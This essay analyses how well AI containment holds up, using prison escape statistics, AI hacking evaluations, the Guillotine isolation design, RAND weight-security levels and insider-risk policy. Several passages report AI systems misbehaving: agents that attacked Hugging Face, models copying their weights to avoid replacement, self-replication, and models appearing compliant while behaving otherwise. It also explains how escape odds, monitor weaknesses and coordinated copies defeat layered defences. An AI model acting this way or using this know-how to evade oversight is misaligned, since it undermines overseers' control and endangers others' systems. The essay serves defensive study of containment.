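The Zero Energy network held against GPT-5.6 Sol in every run, then failed against two newer models in every run they completed. Anyone who had judged it by its record against Sol would have thought it secure. A prison with no escapes poses the same problem, because its record comes only from the people it has held, and a boxed AI may be more capable than any of them.

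### What a perfect record rules out

If nobody has ever escaped from a prison, the observed escape rate is zero, but the true risk is almost certainly higher. Statisticians therefore ask how high the risk could be without making such a record surprising.

Suppose each prisoner-year carries the same independent chance p of an escape. The chance of no escapes in N prisoner-years is then (1 − p)^N. The usual upper limit on p is the value that would make such a record only 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. It works well when N is above 30.

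The supermax prison in Florence, Colorado, opened in November 1994 and held 335 men in July 2024, according to 5280's *The 14 Most Notorious Inmates at the ADX in Florence, Colorado*. By March 2026 it held about 405. An average of 350 men over 32 years gives 11,200 prisoner-years, and 3/11,200 is about 2.7 escapes per 10,000 prisoner-years. The exact average hardly matters, because 300 men would give 3.1 and 400 would give 2.3.

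Florence's record of no escapes can't by itself show that it is more secure than an ordinary prison system. Prisoners in England and Wales escape at a rate of about 1.6 per 10,000 a year, including escapes during journeys. At that rate, Florence would have had about a one in six chance of having no escapes in its whole history. Better evidence of its security is that it holds men whom other prisons couldn't control.

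The formula also assumes that someone would notice an escape. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the study looked, and how many patients it followed for how long. Prisons look thoroughly because they count heads. A laboratory guarding model weights would be less likely to notice a theft. If it noticed only one theft in ten, the upper limit on the theft rate would be 30/N instead of 3/N.

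The limit is also too low if the trials aren't independent. At Florence, the same few hundred men spend years behind the same walls, so 11,200 prisoner-years amount to far fewer than 11,200 separate tests of the prison.

When there are no events to count, estimates of risk depend heavily on prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast dye for medical scans that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The 3/N rule allows a risk of up to 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors start out believing that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, their best estimate after the 167 patients is 0.022 percent. There is no earlier AI box with a known risk to provide a similar starting point. Two people can therefore look at the same year without an escape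 and still disagree almost completely about the risk, if one starts from the record of prisons and the other from Vinge's million-to-one prisoner.

Choosing the highest plausible risk to be on the safe side can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the highest plausible false-positive rate, 3/13,000, gave her only about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder. Using the best estimate of that rate gave about 5 percent. A laboratory could make the same mistake with a monitor that had never given a false alarm. If it assumed the highest plausible rate of false alarms, it would be too quick to dismiss the first real alarm.

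### A small chance, many times over

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. English prisoners on contractors' journeys escaped about once in 54,000 journeys. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 percent over 54,000 journeys and, by the 3/N rule in reverse, 95 percent over 162,000.

A prison system takes about a month to make 54,000 journeys, but software could make that many attempts in much less time. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in the run that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and 1,200 copies would make 54,000 attempts if each tried 45 times.

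But one in 54,000 is the chance of escape per journey, not per attempt, and on most journeys the prisoner presumably didn't try to escape. Suppose prisoners made a serious attempt on one journey in 1,000. The year's 11 escapes would then have come from about 590 attempts, a success rate of about one in 54. An adversary that tried on every journey would need about 54 journeys, rather than 54,000, to have about the same 63 percent chance of escaping.

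The same applies to Florence. If its inmates made a serious attempt once in every 100 prisoner-years, the prison has stopped only 112 attempts, and the upper limit on the chance of escape is 2.7 percent per attempt. Nobody has published the real number of attempts in either case. Without that number, we can't tell how much of a low escape rate is due to the barrier and how much to prisoners who don't try.

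### When one attempt affects the next

Copies of one model attacking one box don't make independent attempts. They know the same tricks and they face the same wall.

Suppose there is one chance in 54 that the box contains a flaw. If it does, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, and if it doesn't, nobody can get out. Each attempt still has an overall chance of one in 54,000. But 54,000 attempts have only about a 2 percent chance of producing an escape, compared with 63 percent if they were independent, because they all depend on the same flaw existing. If it does exist, some copy will almost certainly find it, and about 54 of the attempts will succeed. Those copies can then tell the rest.

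Testing is very useful in a case like this. After several thousand failed attempts, the laboratory could be fairly confident that there was no flaw this model could find. A more capable model might still recognise a flaw that the earlier one couldn't.

Copies that cooperate can do better than independent ones. If exactly one of 54,000 possible passwords opens the box, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of finding it in 54,000 guesses, while copies that share a list and never repeat a guess are certain to find it. By Boole's inequality, if the average chance of success per attempt stays at p, dividing up the work cannot raise the overall chance over n attempts above n × p. But if the copies learn from one another's failures, p goes up.

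Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm that shuts down every copy, the copies will get about 100 attempts on average. Their chance of ever escaping falls to about 0.2 percent, provided they don't all try at once and someone acts on the alarm. OpenAI's responders got a warning on 27 June but advised that the run could continue.

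Several layers of defence give less protection when they share a flaw. If each of two layers has a 1 percent chance of failing, an attacker has one chance in 10,000 of getting through both when they fail independently, but one in 100 when the same flaw opens both. This is why Babcock and colleagues wanted dissimilar barriers.

### How steeply does the risk rise with skill?

So far the adversary has stayed the same. To reason about a stronger one, we need to know how the chance of failure changes with skill. One simple model, which nobody has fitted to prisons and which serves here only as an illustration, is

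P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, d is the difficulty of the barrier, a is the skill of the adversary, and e is about 2.718. Exam designers use the same curve to relate a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a question.

| Difficulty minus skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −4 | 98.2% |

While the barrier is much stronger than the adversary, each additional unit of skill multiplies the chance of success by about 2.7. An adversary who starts with a 0.03 percent chance and gains four units has a 1.8 percent chance, and someone watching a few dozen attempts would probably see no difference. The next four units raise the chance to 50 percent. A barrier can therefore look sound until shortly before it starts failing half the time.

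If we treat a year at Florence as one attempt, the prison's clean record implies that its difficulty exceeds its inmates' skill by at least about 8 units, but the record doesn't measure the gap in skill between those inmates and an AI.

Some barriers hardly weaken as the adversary gets cleverer. A program can't send data down an unconnected cable, however good it is at hacking. This barrier fails mainly when someone plugs the cable in by mistake. We can include such barriers by multiplying skill a by a slope s, so that P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s × a)). The table compares two barriers with a difficulty d of 8, and sets the skill of an ordinary prisoner at zero.

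| Barrier | Skill 0 | Skill 4 | Skill 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on skill (s = 1) | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Barely depends on skill (s = 0.05) | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

The two barriers would have identical records against ordinary prisoners, so we can use prison data to fill in the column for skill 0, but not to determine which row a barrier belongs to.

Real confinement combines both kinds of barrier. English and Welsh prisons released 192 people by mistake in the same year that 14 escaped, so most of the failures were clerical and had little to do with the prisoners' abilities. If every prisoner were a genius, the number of mistaken releases might barely change, but there might be many times more escapes.

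Even the protection from a missing cable depends partly on the AI's skill, since an AI could persuade someone to connect it. But an AI that is good at finding software flaws may not be good at persuasion, so each route out of a box needs its own curve.

### Where is there evidence on the slope?

We can measure how a barrier's failure rate changes with an adversary's skill only if adversaries of different skill have attacked the same barrier and it has sometimes failed. Very little of the human record meets both conditions.

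ESET counted 17 toolkits for crossing air gaps, all built by skilled, well-funded groups, which suggests that skill matters. But nobody knows how often weaker attackers tried, or how often the strong ones failed. State-backed groups also have money, patience and people on the ground, which may explain their success as much as technical ability does.

The supermax prison in Florence, Colorado, has held some unusually good escapers. El Chapo, who arrived in 2019, had twice broken out of maximum-security prisons in Mexico, the second time by riding a motorcycle through a mile-long tunnel, 5280 reports. Another inmate, Powers, had escaped from a different prison by getting over an electric fence and a barbed-wire fence, then stolen a car and driven to Syracuse, New York, to see his son. The authorities caught him after two days. According to A&E, he left the supermax in 2014 when he reached his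 release date, after 15 years in solitary confinement.

Florence held both men, which is encouraging, but they add very few prisoner-years. After about seven years with no escape, El Chapo's chance of escaping in any one year could still be as high as 35 percent by the same 5 percent standard. (The 3/N shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, so this figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/7).) He also had enough money to get a tunnel dug for him, so his Mexican escapes don't show what skill alone can do. Florence has had no escapes by either skilled or ordinary prisoners, so we can't use its record to measure how much their chances of escape differ.

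AI tests come much closer to the right experiment because researchers can run one model after another against the same network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished in three of its ten attempts.

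A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the improvement is uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much almost one time in five by luck. But the newer version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

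The company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on attacks of varying difficulty against real software and hardware. The first three columns below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last column gives each improvement in units of skill on the curve above, with s = 1.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Implied gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
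| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Can't be calculated |

If the model were correct, the gain would be the same in every row. Sol should also have done better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, but it did slightly worse. One number for skill and one for difficulty evidently leave out something important, such as an AI's knowledge of a particular kind of system.

These differences would matter a lot for a forecast. Suppose a barrier starts 8 units ahead of the adversary. If each new model gained 2.3 units, the fourth would have a better than even chance of breaking through. If each gained 0.9, it would take about nine models to reach even odds. A unit of skill on Irregular's challenges also may not equal a unit of skill against a laboratory's box.

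The tests are better at showing how fast skill is growing. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

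Success rates are a poor measure of skill once they reach 0 or 100 percent. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4.

These networks also lacked some safeguards that stop human attackers. None had active defenders, and The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive. Persuasion may improve more slowly with newer models, since the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed no obvious jump between older and newer ones.

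### Which group should the forecast use?

A forecaster has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases from which to take a rate. Any case belongs to many such groups, and their rates can differ widely. An AI that staff connect to the internet for an hour a day could resemble a prisoner being transported, a group that escapes on about one journey in 54,000. It could also resemble a thief in an open prison, a group that absconds 112 times a year per 1,000 prisoners (Ministry of Justice). The second rate is about 6,000 times the first, although one is per journey and the other per year.

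Looking at a narrower class of prisoners doesn't necessarily help. Florence's inmates are more like a determined adversary than the average English prisoner is, but there are far fewer of them, so the upper limit on their escape rate is looser. El Chapo is a closer match still, but he is only one case, and there are no prisoners with superhuman abilities, who would be the most relevant.

AISI could draw on earlier AI models' attacks on earlier test networks, a more suitable reference class than any prison can offer. It still predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack Zero Energy. A reference class of past models is out of date as soon as a better model appears.

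### What an analogy has to share

If no reference class contains a boxed AI, the prison record can support conclusions about one only by analogy. Listing similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with gathering.

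Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The two things must share observable properties, and those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over. The new case also must not be known to lack anything essential to the original. Scientists once explained heat by analogy with a flowing fluid, but by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

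Her causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. Paul Bartha's 2010 version requires a clear connection in the original case, but the connection need not be causal. It also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two cases.

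Bartha's test applies to both arguments about boxing that draw on prisons. The hopeful one is that walls have no intelligence and still hold clever people, so a box could hold a clever AI. A wall works because concrete is harder than a prisoner's hands, and thinking doesn't make his hands harder. A missing network cable holds an AI for much the same reason. A software sandbox holds it only until it finds a flaw, and a more skilled AI is better at finding flaws. The argument therefore supports relying on disconnected hardware but gives little support to relying on software.

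To escape from the prison at Dannemora, Matt and Sweat needed a plan and hacksaw blades from Joyce Mitchell, a prison employee. Their escape is good evidence about boxes whose staff can bring an AI what it asks for, but much weaker evidence about other boxes. It therefore gives only limited support to the pessimistic argument that, because clever prisoners sometimes escape, a cleverer AI surely will.

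A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was probably the better place for life, because cold makes it harder for life to survive. Similarly, a laboratory where many guards chat with the AI is more like a prison than a locked room with one supervised terminal is. That is no reason to expect the laboratory to be safer, since prisoners sometimes escape with the help of friendly staff.

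John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees. Norton thinks the quality of each analogy depends on facts about the particular case. If they are right, arguing about whether an AI is "like a prisoner" in general is pointless. Someone has to work out why each barrier holds people and whether the same reason applies to the AI.

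The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using an analogy to make a conclusion more probable and using it merely to show that an idea is worth investigating. Prison escapes are much more useful for the second purpose. They give a laboratory good reason to test whether an AI can win over its keepers, but they can't show how often it would succeed. Franklin also treated his twelve similarities as a reason to run a test, and ended the list with "Let the experiment be made."

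## Which protections depend on the prisoner being human?

Prisons rely on obvious facts about prisoners, who have bodies, can be in only one place at a time and want to avoid longer sentences. An AI differs in some of these ways, so some protections that work on prisoners would fail on it. A few others would work better on an AI than on any human.

### Walls, searches and headcounts

A prison wall confines a prisoner by blocking his body. An AI has no body, but its hardware stays where people put it, so a disconnected machine in a locked room can still confine it. Software barriers are weaker than these physical ones.

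In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose moving part of the software barrier into the hardware. On an ordinary computer, the supervising software and the program it supervises share processors and memory, and each can leave traces there that the other can read. Guillotine runs them on separate processors, and no wire connects the AI's processors to the supervisor's memory. If the AI needs a file or a network connection, it must leave a request in a shared area of memory, and the supervisor decides whether to carry it out. A bug in the supervisor could still let a harmful request through, so Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the supervisor's software is correct. There is no working system yet.

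Searches rely on officers recognising contraband. Guillotine's supervisor could search an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can search a cell, because it could halt the AI and read everything in its memory. But a large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and the model's own account of its reasoning may be false. The people guarding it might therefore see an escape plan and not recognise it.

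A headcount relies on the prisoner being in one place at a time. An AI can be in many places, so a laboratory has to count copies instead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that companies protect their models from theft by keeping all copies of the weights on a few central systems and tracking every copy on their networks. This makes an unauthorised copy inside the company easier to find, but it can't reveal one that has already left.

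### A stolen copy can't be recalled

Police recapture most escaped prisoners because each one is a single person who has to eat, travel and sleep somewhere. If an AI spread copies of itself, recapturing most of them wouldn't be enough. Suppose defenders had a 92 percent chance of finding each copy, which is about the American recapture rate for escaped prisoners. If there were ten copies, defenders would find all of them about 43 percent of the time. If there were a hundred, they would find all of them about once in 4,000 times. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models can already copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable machines in tests, and pointed out that defenders would have to disable every copy.

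A thief could have the same effect without any help from the AI. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Whoever obtains a leaked model can also remove its safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos makes this point about models whose makers publish the weights.

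Governments would have few good ways to respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else.

Copying an AI has practical limits. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so stealing them is easier to notice than stealing a document. A stolen copy also can't run until someone, or another AI, loads it onto suitable hardware, and the most capable models need many expensive chips.

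### Punishment and speed

Deterrence relies on the prisoner having something to lose, such as a release date. An AI agent that stops running when its task ends may have nothing later to lose, and nobody knows whether a threat would matter to it as it does to a person.

Threatening an AI could even backfire. Air and colleagues cite 2024 tests in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced.

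An AI's speed also makes periodic checks less effective. Officers can check a cell every few hours because a prisoner can't do much in between. David Sweat needed about 85 nights to get out of Clinton prison. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network in a little over five hours in its fastest run, so a daily review of the logs would have been too late.

But keepers can slow an AI down, which they can't do to a prisoner's thoughts. Guillotine's supervisor would examine each request before acting on it, and RAND's stricter security levels include a built-in delay for review. Such delays matter little during a safety test, but a company will be tempted to shorten them when customers are waiting for answers.

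### Keepers, compartments and messages

Bag searches, bans on gifts and two-person rules apply to staff, who would still be human in an AI laboratory. These rules should therefore carry over, though the staff would be dealing with an AI more persuasive than any prisoner.

The rules carry over less well if the monitors are other AIs. An AI monitor doesn't need money, but it may share the blind spots of the model it watches or side with it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that an agent that believes shutdown would harm another agent may have a motive to shield it. Nobody has yet established that this leads current models to collude.

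Compartments work by keeping people from learning things. A prisoner has to learn the guards' routine by watching it, but an AI may already know how its box works when it is put there. Mickens and colleagues want to stop the AI from learning how Guillotine is built, yet they have published the design, which may end up in future models' training data. Some of OpenAI's agents had read the paper about the test they were taking. A laboratory can still keep local details from the AI, such as the names of the people guarding it and what sets off the alarms.

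Against human thieves, compartments are more useful for protecting know-how than for protecting weights, because a researcher can remember a training method and describe it to someone else but can't memorise a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, therefore make compartments the central principle for protecting such methods. Someone who learned enough of these methods could train a similar model without stealing anything from the box.

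Limiting a captive's messages works best when the keepers don't need them. A prison loses nothing it wants by stopping a dangerous inmate's letters, but an AI company runs its model for the output, so it can't cut the model off as easily. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026.

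For the strictest containment, Babcock and colleagues want channels so narrow that the AI can't send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. They also suggest adding noise to the output to destroy hidden messages. This could work for a test with yes-or-no answers, but no one could get useful software through such a channel.

| Protection | What it relies on | Does this hold for an AI? |
|---|---|---|
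| Walls | The prisoner has a body | Yes for the hardware; a software barrier holds until the AI finds a flaw |
| Searches | Officers recognise contraband | Partly; keepers can read its memory but may not understand it |
| Headcounts | The prisoner is in one place at a time | No |
| Recapture | There is only one prisoner to find | No, once copies are outside |
| Deterrence | The prisoner has something to lose | Nobody knows |
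| Rules for keepers | The keepers are people who follow the rules | Yes, unless AIs replace them |
| Compartments | The adversary doesn't already know the secret | Partly; it may know the design but not the local details |
| Limited messages | The keepers can do without the output | Only in some tests |

### What keepers can do to an AI but not to a prisoner

Guillotine's supervisor could freeze an AI between two steps of a calculation, change the contents of its memory and start it again, which no prison governor can do to a prisoner. A laboratory could also reset the AI to an earlier state, erasing everything it had learned about its guards since then.

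A reset doesn't erase what the AI has stored elsewhere, though. OpenAI's agents, for example, left one another instructions on a message board. The keepers would also remember their conversations with the AI, and one who had become fond of it over several months might stay fond of it after the reset.

Testing is a bigger advantage, because a laboratory can give copies of its model an apparent chance to escape 10,000 times, whereas a prison would learn very little by leaving one man's door open once. If no copy took the chance, the 3/N rule would put the upper limit on the rate of escape attempts at 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 attempts over a million real runs. The limit also assumes that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, so a perfect result might mean nothing if the model could recognise the tests.

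An AI doesn't go to court, see a doctor or receive visitors. This removes an important weakness, since English prisoners now escape mostly on trips outside the walls. But its computers still need repairs and its software needs updates, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that delivered software. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to check that an AI hasn't persuaded a technician to add hardware. Companies also copy weights between data centres, and RAND wants the weights encrypted on the way.

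A new AI also has no gang, family or lawyer outside. But it may soon gain allies if it talks to the public or if a foreign government wants its help.

Developers' most important advantage over prisons may be that they can influence an AI's goals. Prisons receive adults whose characters have already formed, while a laboratory can train its model to accept correction. But this influence is imprecise. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls misalignment, in which a model's goals differ from those its makers intended, an open scientific problem. A model can also appear to comply during training and behave differently afterwards. If developers could reliably choose a model's goals, they would have much less need to box it.

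### What carries over to the design of a box

The case for independent layers of protection doesn't depend on the prisoner being human. Guillotine has four layers: supervising software, special processors, physical switches that disconnect or destroy the machines, and laws requiring dangerous models to run on such a system. RAND defines five security levels for model weights and specifies how many independent layers the top three need.

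| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 8 |

Level 5 includes protection equivalent to that for America's most sensitive compartments. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve it. Since then, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been working to turn it into a standard companies can adopt. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

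RAND's levels are about people stealing the weights, while Guillotine is meant to stop the model itself from getting out. A laboratory would need both kinds of protection, because it could keep its weights perfectly safe while the model attacked somebody else's servers.

The two-person rule also carries over, and Guillotine has a stronger version. Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the AI's isolation, but any three can tighten it. Suppose the AI has an independent 10 percent chance of persuading each administrator. If any one of them could release it, its chance of getting out would be about 52 percent. Requiring five reduces that to about 1 in 5,700. Even if the AI persuaded four, the other three could shut it down.

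The administrators wouldn't really be independent, though. If there were a 1 percent chance that the AI could find an argument that worked on everyone, its chance of release would be at least 1 percent, however many signatures the laboratory required. Letting three administrators tighten the isolation also creates a risk, because Guillotine's strictest setting destroys the hardware by fire, flood or similar means. An outsider who bribed three of them could destroy a data centre.

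Checks that prevent setup mistakes should work for an AI of any ability. Before loading a model, Guillotine's control terminal would verify that the hardware and supervising software were genuine. RAND's level 3 requires frequent comparisons between each system and a trusted baseline.

These checks can still miss a mistake in the plan itself. Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between two companies. If the approved configuration had included that connection, checking the machines against the configuration would have found nothing wrong. The laboratory should also try to reach the internet from inside the box before putting the AI there.

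Finally, a laboratory needs to decide in advance what happens when a protection fails. Guillotine's supervisor and its control console would exchange regular signals, and if either stopped receiving them, the system would power down and physically disconnect its cables. A prison has no equivalent, because inmates can still act when the officers leave. Guillotine can also take smaller steps first, such as restricting the AI's inputs and outputs, or cutting them off completely while leaving it running for inspection.

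A switch in the data centre can't stop a copy that is running elsewhere, so the plan has to cover escaped copies too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. This can be hard even for the developer. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the Guillotine proposal, each system would identify itself as a host for a potentially dangerous AI whenever it contacted another computer. That would help trace attacks made through approved connections, but not attacks that bypassed the supervisor.

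### Prisoner or employee?

Many companies want AI to do work that requires access to their files and systems. For them, an employee with limited access may be a better model than a prisoner. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) suggests imagining an AI system as a very new, very junior person and deciding when it should stop and check with someone.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay on 10 October 2026 that companies should treat models as insider risks. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, his reason is that any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are "necessarily malicious". He wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

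NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists seven principles from Nadella's essay. Under these, no model should be the only check on its own work or able to grant itself permissions, and its actions should leave records that it can't alter. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Nadella also wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised and contain it, so he would still box a model that he treats as an insider.

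Governments wrote their insider-risk programmes for people. Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, point out that most American definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel. But AI models have been running on classified military networks. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously, and withdrawing their access if they misbehave. These measures roughly correspond to vetting, continuous evaluation and the loss of a clearance.

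Security measures designed for people may be an unreliable basis for containing AI. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, favours adapting them but says that many have little solid evidence behind them. Vetting also relies on a person's history, which a new model lacks, though a laboratory can partly make up for this by testing copies of the model.

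A company can fire an engineer who misbehaves and keep the others, but if one copy of a model misbehaves, the company may have to withdraw every copy, because they all have the same weights and perhaps the same tendency. It will be reluctant to do that if the model writes most of its code.

Human insiders rarely conspire, but about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, so we can't infer from their rate how often AIs doing office work would join an attack. Still, a security plan that expects one bad employee at a time could fail badly against hundreds of copies of an AI acting at once.

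The insider model suits an AI that needs access to do its job. The prison model is better for a test in which developers have told an AI to attack computers and switched off its safeguards, because nobody would give an employee those instructions and let him choose his own targets.

### Is it wrong to treat an AI as a prisoner?

The comparison doesn't have to assume that the AI is hostile, although one objection is that it does. A better box could have kept the models of 2026 out of real companies' systems, whatever the models' motives.

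Quarantine may be a fairer comparison than prison, because it confines people who have done nothing wrong and is meant to last only until others know whether they are dangerous. Babcock and colleagues likewise think that an AI that had learned human values and accepted correction would no longer need containment.

A more serious objection is that confinement may wrong the AI itself. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that earlier research on AI welfare counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as prima facie harms, meaning harms unless something else justifies them. These are also the standard ways to control an AI, and the power to reset a model's memory seems much harder to justify if the model has interests of its own.

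Nobody knows whether any current AI has such interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns against both protecting systems that don't matter morally and neglecting systems that do. The first mistake could mean giving up useful safety measures for nothing, and the second could mean mistreating a being, perhaps in thousands of copies. Microsoft's guidelines state that AI models should not have rights or legal personhood, according to Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*. That policy covers how to treat models, but it doesn't settle whether they can be harmed.

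Uncertainty about whether an AI matters morally doesn't rule out boxing it, since a dangerous AI could harm many people. But it gives keepers a reason to prefer reversible measures, such as pausing a model, when these are as safe as destroying it. An AI's welfare may also matter for safety. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect their behaviour whether or not the systems matter morally.

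*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, records the view that giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages could improve their welfare and make people safer. An AI that cared about its property would have something to lose, so deterrence might start to work on it. But it could also pay a keeper to let it out.
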